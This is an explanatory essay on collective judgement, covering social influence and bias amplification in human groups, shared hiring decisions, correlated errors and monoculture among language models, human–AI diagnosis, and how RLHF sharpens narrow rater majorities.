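When everyone moves halfway to the mean, the average individual squared error falls by 70% and the crowd's error stays the same. Individuals in an experiment can therefore become more accurate after seeing each other's answers even if the crowd does not. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions. Their median individual error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after they saw the others' answers and to 9.8 after another round, a drop that convergence alone could produce.

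Becker, Brackbill and Centola found a more hopeful result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They had 1,360 people estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. Most worked in networks of 40 and could revise their estimates twice after seeing their contacts' average answer. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts, the crowd's mean estimate became more accurate. People whose first guess was good tended to revise it less, so the others moved towards them, as in the third row of the table. In centralised networks, one person was connected to everyone else and pulled the crowd towards their guess. Whether this helped depended on that guess, as in the last two rows.

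These results are compatible with those of Lorenz and colleagues. The improvement in the third row is small enough that an experiment with twelve groups of twelve could easily miss it. The warning about confidence still applies, because people in a decentralised network see the same reassuring agreement whether or not the crowd is right.

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of influence depends jointly on how centralised the network is and how the first estimates are distributed. In the earlier example, the guesses were 99, 100, 101, 102 and 150, and the truth was 100. If everyone else moved halfway towards one person, the mean would get closer to the truth unless that person was the one who guessed 150. But if the guesses are 90,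 95, 100, 105 and 110, the mean is already right, and the same move would make it worse unless that person was the one who guessed 100.

If better-informed people revise their estimates less, their stubbornness might help to identify them. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes improving a group's answer by using differences in how people respond to others' estimates. This would be useful where nobody has a record of past accuracy, but it would fail where the people most attached to their first answer are also the most prejudiced, which seems quite possible in hiring.

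In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019), Becker, Porter and Centola asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions that tend to bring out partisan bias. Participants saw only the estimates of others in their own party, yet their answers became more accurate and the two parties' estimates moved closer together. But they exchanged only numbers, without the arguments, loyalties and insults that accompany most political discussion.

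Exchanging arguments can also help. In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018), Navajas and colleagues asked a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires general knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual answers.

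Four groups contain only 20 people, so their advantage can't come from cancelling more noise. Discussion must have removed some error that averaging leaves behind, perhaps because one person could explain why another's reasoning gave too low a figure. The groups also stayed independent of each other, so a mistake in one did not spread to the rest. This is good evidence for debate on questions where people can check each other's reasoning, but weaker evidence for judgements of character, where five interviewers with the same prejudice may find each other's reasons convincing.

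### When people add up votes

In most of these experiments, people gave numbers and moved towards an average, which preserves a shared bias but does not enlarge it. The bias can grow when people make yes-or-no judgements, because they may treat other people's votes as extra evidence.

Hardy and colleagues built a model of this process and tested it with a simple task. People saw 100 blue and green dots for one second and said which colour was more common. Some of them first learned how many people in a previous group had chosen each colour for a picture with the same numbers of dots. In the model,

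log-odds of choosing green = α(k − n/2) + γ + β

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing green divided by the chance of choosing blue, so 0 means a 50% chance of choosing green. Of the n people in the previous group, k chose green, and α is the weight a newcomer gives to their answers. γ is the evidence in the picture, and β is the newcomer's own lean towards green.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining evidence, if newcomers treat each earlier answer as an independent clue with the same chance of being right. This is a mistake when the earlier group shares their lean, because their own judgement already includes it and the earlier answers add it again.

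Suppose each group has eight people, the picture gives no clue (γ = 0), everyone has a lean towards green of β = 0.25, and α is 0.2. If people judged alone, 56.2% would choose green, or about 4.5 people in eight. That is 0.5 more than an even split, so the next group's log-odds of choosing green rise by about 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

| Group | Share choosing green |
|---|---|
| First, judging alone | 56.2% |
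| Second | 58.6% |
| Third | 59.6% |
| Fourth | 60.0% |
| Eventually | 60.2% |

These figures follow the average and ignore chance differences between groups. The bias grows at each step, but by less each time. Near 50%, raising the log-odds by 1 raises the chance of choosing green by about a quarter, which adds n/4 green answers for the next group to see. Each step therefore passes on αn/4 of the previous increase, and the total lean grows to about

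β / (1 − αn/4)

With eight people and α = 0.2, αn/4 is 0.4, so the lean grows by two-thirds. If αn/4 is above 1, the even split is no longer stable, and a small lean can push the groups towards a lopsided majority.

Hardy and colleagues fitted the model to their first experiment and estimated α at 0.232, which makes αn/4 about 0.46. People were cautious about each other's answers, treating each as if it were right about 53% of the time, although people working alone were right about 61% of the time. If newcomers had treated the eight answers as independent clues, each right 61% of the time, αn/4 would have been about 1.8. Giving others' answers the weight their accuracy seemed to justify could therefore have made the bias much worse.

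### More accurate and more biased

The first experiment had 2,400 participants. Each of its four conditions had ten networks, and each network consisted of eight successive groups of eight new people. To create a bias, Hardy and colleagues gave some participants a bonus point for every dot of one colour. They earned these points whatever they answered, plus 50 more for a correct answer, so honest answers earned the most. The bonus could still bias their judgements, because people tend to see what they hope to see. In the conditions without a colour bonus, each participant also had an assigned colour but did not know it.

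| Condition | Correct answers | Answers matching the assigned colour |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no colour bonus | 60.4% | 52.6% |
| Seeing others' answers, no colour bonus | 65.4% | 51.2% |
| Alone, colour bonus | 60.8% | 56.2% |
| Seeing others' answers, colour bonus | 64.6% | 61.8% |

The assigned colour was the right answer for half of the pictures, so unbiased people would choose it 50% of the time. Among people with a bonus, seeing others' answers raised the bias from 6.2 to 11.8 points but also improved accuracy. The model predicts both changes because earlier answers reflect both real evidence about the picture (γ) and the shared bias (β), and later participants cannot separate the two.

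Accuracy differs between two kinds of picture, but the overall figure doesn't show this. We can calculate the accuracy on each kind from the table.

| Pictures | Correct alone | Correct after seeing others' answers |
|---|---|---|
| The bonus colour was more common | 67% | 76% |
| The other colour was more common | 55% | 53% |

People improved only on pictures where the right answer was also the one they wanted. They did slightly worse on the others. Hardy and colleagues likewise found, in an exploratory analysis, that sharing information helped specifically when the right answer matched people's bias. A hiring committee that wants to appoint a certain kind of candidate could become more accurate on average without getting better at recognising when such a candidate is the wrong choice.

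This resembles the way a classifier exaggerates the bias in its labels. In the model, seeing other people's answers strengthens the evidence and the lean together, so people choose more consistently but still draw the line between blue and green in the wrong place. A classifier trained on many individual answers would learn the same line. An ideal classifier would therefore be about equally biased whether its labellers had worked alone or seen each other's answers, so the two kinds of amplification need not multiply each other. The real participants fit the model only roughly, because people in the networks had a somewhat stronger lean than people working alone (0.37 against 0.27), even after allowing for the answers they saw.

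### Changing which answers people see

Hardy and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by changing which earlier answers people saw. Their method gives each answer a weight:

weight = chance of this answer without the person's bias / chance of this answer from this person

Suppose a picture gives no clue to the right answer, and everyone in the previous group is biased towards green and chooses it 60% of the time. A green answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, and a blue answer gets 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. If six people chose green and two chose blue, the total weights are 5 and 2.5. The algorithm then draws eight answers at random, with replacement, according to these weights. On average, the next group sees 5.3 green answers instead of 6.

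The algorithm estimates each person's lean by comparing their answers to all of the pictures with everyone else's. It doesn't require the correct answers, so it can be used more widely than methods that rank judges by past accuracy.

The second experiment had 2,464 participants, and everyone in a network earned the bonus for the same colour. The third had 960 participants and only two successive groups. The second group was more likely to see answers from more biased people in the first, much as people with extreme views may post more on social media.

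| Result | Alone | Seeing others' answers | Seeing reweighted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: chose the bonus colour | 54.0% | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| Second experiment: correct | 57.4% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Third experiment: chose the bonus colour | 52.7% | 57.6% | 54.0% |
| Third experiment: correct | – | 59.4% | 59.9% |

Reweighting removed about four-fifths of the added bias in the second experiment and almost three-quarters in the third. It did not significantly reduce accuracy in either experiment. Given the uncertainty in the second experiment's estimate, accuracy there could have fallen by up to about two percentage points, which is less than half of the gain from seeing others' answers.

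Hardy and colleagues also simulated networks of up to 256 people in which a few had far more contacts than the rest. Reweighting reduced the bias in every network. But the simulated people followed the model fitted to the first experiment, so the simulations do not test how people would respond in a real social network.

The method also depends on knowing what an unbiased population looks like. Equal numbers of people earned bonuses for blue and for green, so the researchers could assume that the average lean was zero. In other settings, they suggest aiming for the average of the wider population, which would correct a group that differs from that average but would leave any bias the whole population shares.

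### Hiring committees that share their results

Hardy and colleagues induced a bias in people and found that it grew. Sharing information can also create a bias among people who start with none. Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, studied teams of ten managers who repeatedly hired from ten groups of candidates. In each round, every manager picked a group and learned whether the hire succeeded. Some managers saw only their own results, while others saw the choices and results of all ten managers on their team.

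There were three kinds of managers. The first were simulated learners that updated their estimates by Bayes' rule. They chose whom to hire by Thompson sampling, which means they drew a plausible success rate at random for each group, based on the results so far, and picked the group with the highest draw. The second were copies of GPT-4o, then a recent OpenAI model. The third were 2,000 people recruited online, who earned more if their hires succeeded.

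When one group was better than the rest, sharing helped all three. When all groups were equally good, sharing did not increase the number of successful hires, but it concentrated hires in fewer groups. The last two columns below show the number of equally used groups that would give the same entropy as the actual hires, so 10 means a perfectly even spread.

| Managers | Rounds | Gain from sharing when one group was best | Groups in use, working alone | Groups in use, sharing |
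|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian learners | 1,000 | 2.1% | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 200 | 4.8% | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| People | 50 | 17.0% | 8.5 | 3.0 |

When the groups of candidates were equal, one group received over half of the final-round hires in more than 78% of the human teams that shared results. One participant said they had watched whom the others were voting for and "followed their lead". GPT-4o managers that shared results made about 80% of their hires from one group.

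This can begin with a single early failure. Suppose each of ten Bayesian managers starts with a different group, and only the hire from group 7 fails. If the managers work alone, nine of them don't know about that failure, and each has a 9.1% chance of trying group 7 next. On average, the ten make 0.84 hires from it in the next round, close to the one hire it would get under an equal split. If they share results, every manager knows that group 7 failed and the others succeeded. Each then has only a 0.5% chance of trying group 7, for an average of 0.05 hires between them, so they have little chance to discover that the failure was bad luck.

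Gao and Bai measured how evenly the whole team hired, so an even spread doesn't mean that each manager was fair. Wu and colleagues found that single decision-makers who hire repeatedly also form stereotypes. But managers who work alone may favour different groups, so a candidate whom one overlooks may appeal to another. Sharing makes their errors correlated, so everyone in a team avoids the same candidates. Chance decides which group comes out ahead in each team, so the bias would have no common direction across many teams.

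The size of the effect depends heavily on how much the managers explore. Gao and Bai varied the rules for the Bayesian learners, with all groups succeeding 90% of the time.

| How the learners chose | Fall in entropy caused by sharing |
|---|---|
| Best record so far, with 10% of choices at random | 36.0% |
| Best record so far, with 50% of choices at random | 9.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 11.1% |
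| Thompson sampling, expecting 90% success at the start | 3.4% |
| Thompson sampling, expecting 10% success at the start | 99.2% |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.3% |

Learners who expected most hires to fail settled almost entirely on one group, because early successes made it look far better than the groups they hadn't tried. Optimistic learners kept trying the others. The upper confidence bound rule, which the exploring model in *Hiring as Exploration* uses, almost eliminated the effect. Having more groups to choose from also reduced it, while adding managers increased it until there were about as many managers as groups.

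The title's claim that bias emerges "even from rational social learning" therefore holds much better for some sensible rules than for others. The experiments make a stronger case against sharing results without also encouraging people to explore. When groups really differ, extra exploration means that some hires go to weaker groups, but a team could assign the exploring to a few members instead of leaving it to chance.

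The larger effect for GPT-4o does not show that the model was more prejudiced than the people. Gao and Bai tested many prompts before choosing one, and they set the model's temperature to zero, so its answers varied little. When the ten copies shared results, they all received the same summary table, so it isn't surprising that these nearly identical copies usually reached the same conclusion.

A later version of the study, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, added hiring professionals. Kommersant's *Предвзятость при коллективном найме* (2026), a Russian news report on the version published in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, gives the results. The researchers asked 400 people who had recruitment experience or had studied a related field to choose interns from ten universities. Two of the universities were equally good and better than the rest. Together they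 received 82.4% of hires when participants shared information and 56% when each participant chose alone. But when participants shared information, one of the two received 69.6% of all hires and the other only 12.8%.

In this test, sharing judgements directed more hires to the two best universities, but graduates of one had less than a fifth of the other's share despite being just as good. Kommersant does not report how unevenly people chose between the two when they worked alone, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from sharing. The task was also a game, and real recruiters would know more about an applicant than the name of a university.

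According to Kommersant, the researchers conclude that urging recruiters to be objective is not enough, and that employers should change how colleagues exchange information. The 2025 preprint compared only full sharing with no sharing, so it doesn't show whether a compromise, such as sharing results after everyone has tried several groups, would keep most of the benefit.

### Why some human chains amplify bias

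In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, by contrast, a chain of people passed on a slight bias without increasing it. The dots experiments help explain the difference.

The most important reason is probably that people in the dots experiments shared an incentive. It made every newcomer lean the same way, and the earlier answers reinforced that lean. The people who judged faces had no reason to prefer one answer, and their slight lean towards "sad" faded with practice. Hardy and colleagues' comparison supports this explanation. Without a colour bonus, people who saw others' answers were more accurate than people working alone but no more likely to choose their assigned colour.

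Participants in the dots experiments also saw eight answers at once, all about a picture with the same numbers of dots as the one they were about to judge. Eight answers reveal a shared bias more clearly than one does. If people saw only one answer and gave it the same weight as each of the eight, αn/4 would fall from 0.46 to 0.06, and the model's bias would grow by about 6% instead of almost doubling. In the chain with faces, people saw one answer for each array and then judged different arrays, so they could learn a general tendency from the answers but could not use them as evidence about the new faces.

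In the condition where participants saw other people's answers, Glickman and Sharot also used a stricter test than Hardy and colleagues. They measured the first answer each participant gave, before seeing anyone else's answer to the same array. Hardy and colleagues measured answers that people gave after seeing the previous group's choices, so copying could add to the bias. Their experiment shows how biased a group's decisions become while its members can see each other's votes, but not whether those people would still be more biased the next day, working alone.

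The number of handovers probably matters least. The first experiment with dots had seven, while the chain with faces had only one. But in the worked example of the model, the first handover produces about 60% of the eventual increase. In the third experiment, bias rose from 2.7 points to 7.6 after just one handover, although the most biased people there were the most likely to be heard.

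## What happens when the judges are AI models

People's errors become more alike when they see each other's answers. Language models can share errors even when they answer separately, because their developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. An employer who asks three companies' models to score an applicant may therefore get much less information than three independent opinions would provide.

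### Wrong in the same way

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose at random among the wrong answers |
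|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Almost every pair of models agreed more often than random choice would predict. That is a low bar. Two students who had never met would probably also agree more often than chance, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone who doesn't know the right one.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for pairs of models from the same company and 8 points higher for pairs with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Perhaps the questions that good models still get wrong tend to have one especially plausible wrong answer, or a mistake in the answer key. Either way, a buyer who picks the best model from each of several companies will tend to pick models that make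 the same mistakes.

Shared errors also matter when developers use one model to grade another, as they often do to save the cost of human graders. Suppose both models get the same 15 out of 100 questions wrong and give the same wrong answer to 60% of those. The grader will then mark nine wrong answers as right. Kim and colleagues found that model graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

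Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 newer models, including GPT-5.6, against a stricter baseline. They estimated how likely the other models were to choose each wrong answer, and on average pairs still shared more errors than this predicted. To find a way to choose models with less in common, they also had the models answer open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' texts compressed together than apart, which indicates shared patterns in the writing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared error averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for those with the least similar. It barely varied with differences in the answers' meaning (0.141 against 0.139). Nobody has yet shown that a crowd chosen with the compression measure does better.

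### Three forecasters worth little more than one

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. The average barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula for the effective number of judges, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

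Any group of forecasters would show some of this correlation. If three people each say that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, all three will miss by 50 percentage points in the same direction, however it lands. The figure of 1.2 is therefore a reasonable guide to how little averaging these models helps, but it doesn't show that they reason alike. Spiro also says that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, but that comparison is fair only if the human figures come from similar yes-or-no questions.

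The models also shared a bias, which the correlation doesn't measure. They overestimated the chance of "yes" by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, so their average was still 11 points too high.

### Have the errors reached human forecasters?

If people consult these models before forecasting, the models' errors could spread to the human crowd. Spiro looked for this effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For each one, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023.

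Spiro found no detectable influence of the models' answers on the crowd's forecasts after allowing for the crowd's movement towards the truth as news came in. The crowd moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20, but those answers tended to lie in the same direction as the truth. After the adjustment, the crowd moved an extra 0.2 points for every 10 points between its forecast and the models', with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 0.7. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and Spiro estimates that a better test would need about 500 questions.

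The timing further weakens the test, because ChatGPT had been public for only two months by the second date and Spiro measured the influence of models released later. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the result about ordinary users in 2026.

Spiro also compared where people and models went wrong across five topics. The two patterns of bias had a correlation of 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. Spiro concludes that the models inherited their biases from people. This is plausible, since people wrote most of the training text, but each correlation is based on five data points and neither is statistically significant. The evidence that people absorb a model's bias still comes mainly from laboratory experiments like Glickman and Sharot's.

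### Ten copies of one model

A company that wants many judgements cheaply may run the same model many times. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet against each other on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets of ten copies were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone. Markets of forty did no better than the single copy.

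Copies of a model differ only because the model picks its words partly at random, so a high correlation is not surprising. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 from before and after preference training. In this step, developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the one that people or another model preferred.

| Model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Ten copies worth, before | Ten copies worth, after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
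|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 64% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 68% | 78% |

Preference training made the larger model much more accurate and its copies more alike. A developer would probably accept that trade, because one good answer is more useful than ten varied but worse ones. But the similarity misleads anyone who asks the model again and treats the repeated answer as confirmation.

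Telling each copy to play a different role, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Mixing models from different families lowered it to about 0.40, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Making the answers much more random lowered it to 0.21, but accuracy fell to 62%. These were mostly small models, and the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may have made shared errors more common than elsewhere.

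### One applicant, every employer

Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models with the same errors. The same mistake can then get a person rejected everywhere.

Bommasani and colleagues had 939 applicants scored by 495 of pymetrics' models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But people apply to a few similar jobs, not to all of them. When the researchers restricted each applicant to models for related positions, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

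This comparison does not distinguish mistaken rejections from justified ones. If some applicants really are less suited to the jobs, even employers who make no mistakes and decide entirely independently will tend to reject the same people. In the earlier experiment with 83,000 applications, which found no excess of repeated rejections, researchers invented the applicants and designed their CVs to be equally appealing. This removed one of the main reasons for employers to agree, so part of the difference between the two studies may come from the applicants rather than the shared vendor.

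The same problem affects a simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which each employer picked a language model at random to rank real CVs and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% under random rankings. Some of that 20% were probably poor matches for the job.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) offer better evidence of shared bias in *Monocultural Biases*, because they changed an applicant's apparent identity but not the qualifications. They gave ten open models, including Gemma 3, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3, a vacancy and two applicants and asked which one to call for an interview. One applicant's name signalled race and sex, and the graduation date signalled age. The researchers repeated each choice 20 times per model and counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other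 applicant more than half the time.

They also compared each finished model with its base version, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to be a useful assistant.

| Applicants | Excluded by base models | Excluded by finished models |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded demographic group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded demographic group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

The rise in the first row is not necessarily bad. Only one applicant in each pair can win, so ten perfect models would agree every time and exclude about half of the applicants. Finished models gave more weight to skills, job titles and degrees, and Bone and colleagues attribute most of the rise to this.

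The finished models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones with the same qualifications. In eight of the ten model families, the later training increased the bias against older applicants. The models tended to favour women and Black applicants, but later training changed these preferences less consistently. In the Olmo models, the age bias grew mainly when developers trained them to imitate example answers, a step that comes before preference training, so removing preference training alone would probably not eliminate the bias.

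### Does monoculture leave more people out?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the worry about exclusion is overstated. With 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will go without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. The applicant every employer ranks second will still get a job, because the top applicant can take only one. Applicants who rank highly may even gain, since they get offers from every employer and can take the job they like best.

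This is right about the number of people left out in one round of hiring, but an applicant may go through many rounds. If employers keep using the same ranking, the same ten people could be left out each time, whereas separate rankings would spread the rejections across more people. Somebody else getting the job doesn't make up for the harm to a person whom one model's mistake can keep out of work for years.

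A shared algorithm can also make employers worse off. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that hire one person each, with the firms choosing in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiters or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Under certain conditions, both firms will choose the algorithm even though they would hire better people on average if neither used it.

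In a simple example, three candidates are worth 100, 40 and 10 to an employer. The algorithm ranks them correctly 56% of the time and otherwise puts them in random order, while each firm's recruiters rank them correctly 50% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person one firm hires.

| This firm uses | If the other firm uses its recruiters | If the other firm uses the algorithm |
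|---|---|---|
| Its recruiters | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| The algorithm | 64.1 | 61.2 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and end up with 61.2 instead of 61.9. When the shared ranking is wrong, both firms can make the same mistake. Recruiters are less accurate, but a second set would sometimes spot a good candidate the first had missed.

The loss in this example is about 1%, and a much more accurate algorithm would remove it. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that firms choosing freely reach an outcome at least half as good as the best possible one, and usually much closer to it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seriously threaten overall welfare in the kind of market it studied. Both results concern the average quality of hires, so they do not show that the individuals who lose out are treated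 fairly.

Hedden and Raghavan also point out that one shared algorithm can combine many judgments. In their simulations, employers hired the best people when they all used the average of many independent scores, did slightly worse when each used its own score, and did worst when they all used a single score with no averaging. The advantage of averaging depends on the scores being independent, and scores from today's language models are not. Any errors left in the average would also affect an applicant at every employer.

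### Training models that fail on different people

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a developer with only one set of training data can produce several accurate models that rarely all misjudge the same person. If each model had its own data and a 10% chance of misjudging a given applicant, three models would all misjudge that applicant only 0.1% of the time. They aim to get close to this rate with one set of data.

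Cohen and colleagues' method starts from a training procedure that almost always produces the same model from different samples of data, as long as its random choices stay the same. The developer runs this procedure several times on one sample, with new random choices each time. Because the result depends much more on those choices than on the sample, each run gives an applicant something close to a fresh chance. They proved that the probability of the applicant failing every time shrinks exponentially with the number of runs.

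Rerunning does not help if the data contain nobody like the applicant. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual background. A sample of 1,000 records then has a 37% chance of including no such person, much as rare cases disappear in model collapse, and every model may reject the whole group. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records. Cohen and colleagues proved that some extra data is always needed in the worst case. Their results are mathematical, and they did not test the method on real hiring decisions.

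### When a weaker judge helps

A mixed crowd is most useful if it beats its best member, because otherwise one could simply use that member. For two unbiased judges, the condition is easy to work out. Let r be the typical error of the worse judge divided by that of the better one. Their plain average beats the better judge if

r < √(ρ² + 3) − ρ

If two judges' errors are independent, averaging their judgments improves on the first judge alone even when the second's typical error is up to 73% larger. That limit falls to 38% at a correlation of 0.4, like that between model families in the betting experiment, and to 13% at 0.77, the average for Spiro's three models.

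A weighted average of the judges' answers can be more accurate than a plain average. If ρ is greater than 1/r, the best weight for the worse judge is negative. Its errors are similar to the better judge's but larger, so subtracting a little of its answer cancels some of their shared error.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) found weights of this kind when combining 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models forecast questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. A statistical method learned the weights from 160 older questions, and nine of the 15 models got negative weights. Models whose errors were less like the others' tended to get larger weights, while accuracy hardly mattered. With only 15 models, this pattern could be due to chance.

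Douven scored each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower scores are better. On 94 questions settled after all the models' training data ended, the plain average scored 0.313 and the weighted combination 0.241. The combination also beat every individual model. But answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so the plain average did worse than that and the weighted combination barely better. Some of the improvement may have come from less confident forecasts. The weighting also added some real information, because the combination gave a true statement a higher probability than a false one in 63% of pairs, compared with 50% for the plain average.

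These results seem to conflict with *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), by Schoenegger and colleagues. According to Douven, that study found the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 questions statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people. With 31 questions, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. The human crowds also differed, since Schoenegger's volunteers forecast at a single point in time, while Manifold's traders kept revising their bets and reacting to each other. In Douven's study, the plain average of the models' forecasts on 208 questions scored 0.266, about twice the market's 0.132 on the date the newest models' training data ended. Douven did not let the models search the internet, so systems that can look up recent news might do better.

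### Doctors and models together

Adding people to a crowd of models is a natural way to bring in different errors, and the best evidence that this can improve the crowd comes from medical diagnosis. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases and more than 40,000 diagnoses by physicians. They gave the same cases to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. They combined the lists by giving a diagnosis more points for ranking higher on a list and for coming from a source that had been accurate on other cases.

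Adding physicians to a single model, or to all five models together, improved accuracy. Individual physicians did worse than four of the five models, so the gain came from differences between the physicians' errors and the models'. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A physician named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, compared with 51% of all cases. The cases the models missed were therefore harder than average for physicians too, which means the two groups' errors were not independent, but they differed enough for the combination to improve accuracy.

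These figures also imply a limit on the gain. If a model misses 34% of diagnoses and a physician supplies 30% of those, even perfectly combining the two lists would add only about 10 percentage points. In practice the gain would be smaller, because wrong diagnoses will displace some correct ones when the lists are merged.

Combining AI models can make diagnoses more accurate. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), single models listed the correct diagnosis among their top five in 59% of cases on average, and four models together did so in 78%. The gain over the best model, GPT-4, was smaller. The published averages with and without GPT-4 imply that it scored about 72% alone, so adding the other three raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Zöller and colleagues found that combined models clearly beat the best single model when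 the correct diagnosis could be anywhere in the top five, but only matched it when the first diagnosis had to be correct.

Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups have an advantage particularly on open-ended questions with many possible answers, rather than on yes-or-no decisions. This is probably because judges who get an open-ended question wrong can give many different answers, so the points for wrong answers are split while those for the correct answer add up, whereas everyone who gets a yes-or-no question wrong gives the same answer.

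Mixing can also fail to help when one member is much better than the rest. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with conventional resources or with an AI system that compared its opinion with theirs. Clinicians scored 75% without the AI and 82% to 85% with it, but the AI alone scored 90%. The difference between the AI alone and the clinicians who used it was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't prove that the clinicians made the AI's answers worse, but there is no sign that they improved them either. In Zöller's study a fixed formula decided how much each opinion counted, whereas these clinicians had to decide for themselves when to trust the AI.

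## How training on human ratings treats disagreement

When companies tune a language model on many raters' judgements of its answers, they combine those judgements with a formula, as Zöller and colleagues did with opinions. The raters are a crowd inside the feedback loop, and pooling their judgements might cancel their errors if those errors were independent. But the usual method does more than average the ratings, and it can turn a narrow majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers.

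### From a 60% majority to a 98% answer

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, describe three steps:

1. Raters see pairs of answers and say which they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, so that differences in score predict the raters' choices.
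3. Developers train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

The reward model usually assumes that

ln(share preferring A / share preferring B) = r(A) − r(B)

where r is an answer's score. If 60% of raters prefer A, the gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

The third step maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities are from the starting model's. (Here β is the weight of the penalty.) The model that does this best gives each answer a probability proportional to

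starting probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1. The tuned model's odds of giving A are then e^(0.405/0.1), or 1.5¹⁰, which is about 58 to 1, so it gives A 98% of the time.

| Raters who prefer A | Tuned model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | More than 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | More than 99.99% |
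| 80% | 80% | More than 99.99% | More than 99.99% |

If the model starts out equally likely to give A or B and β is 1, training leads it to match the raters' preferences, giving A 60% of the time and B 40%. But according to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. More raters would not help, because they would only measure the 60% more precisely.

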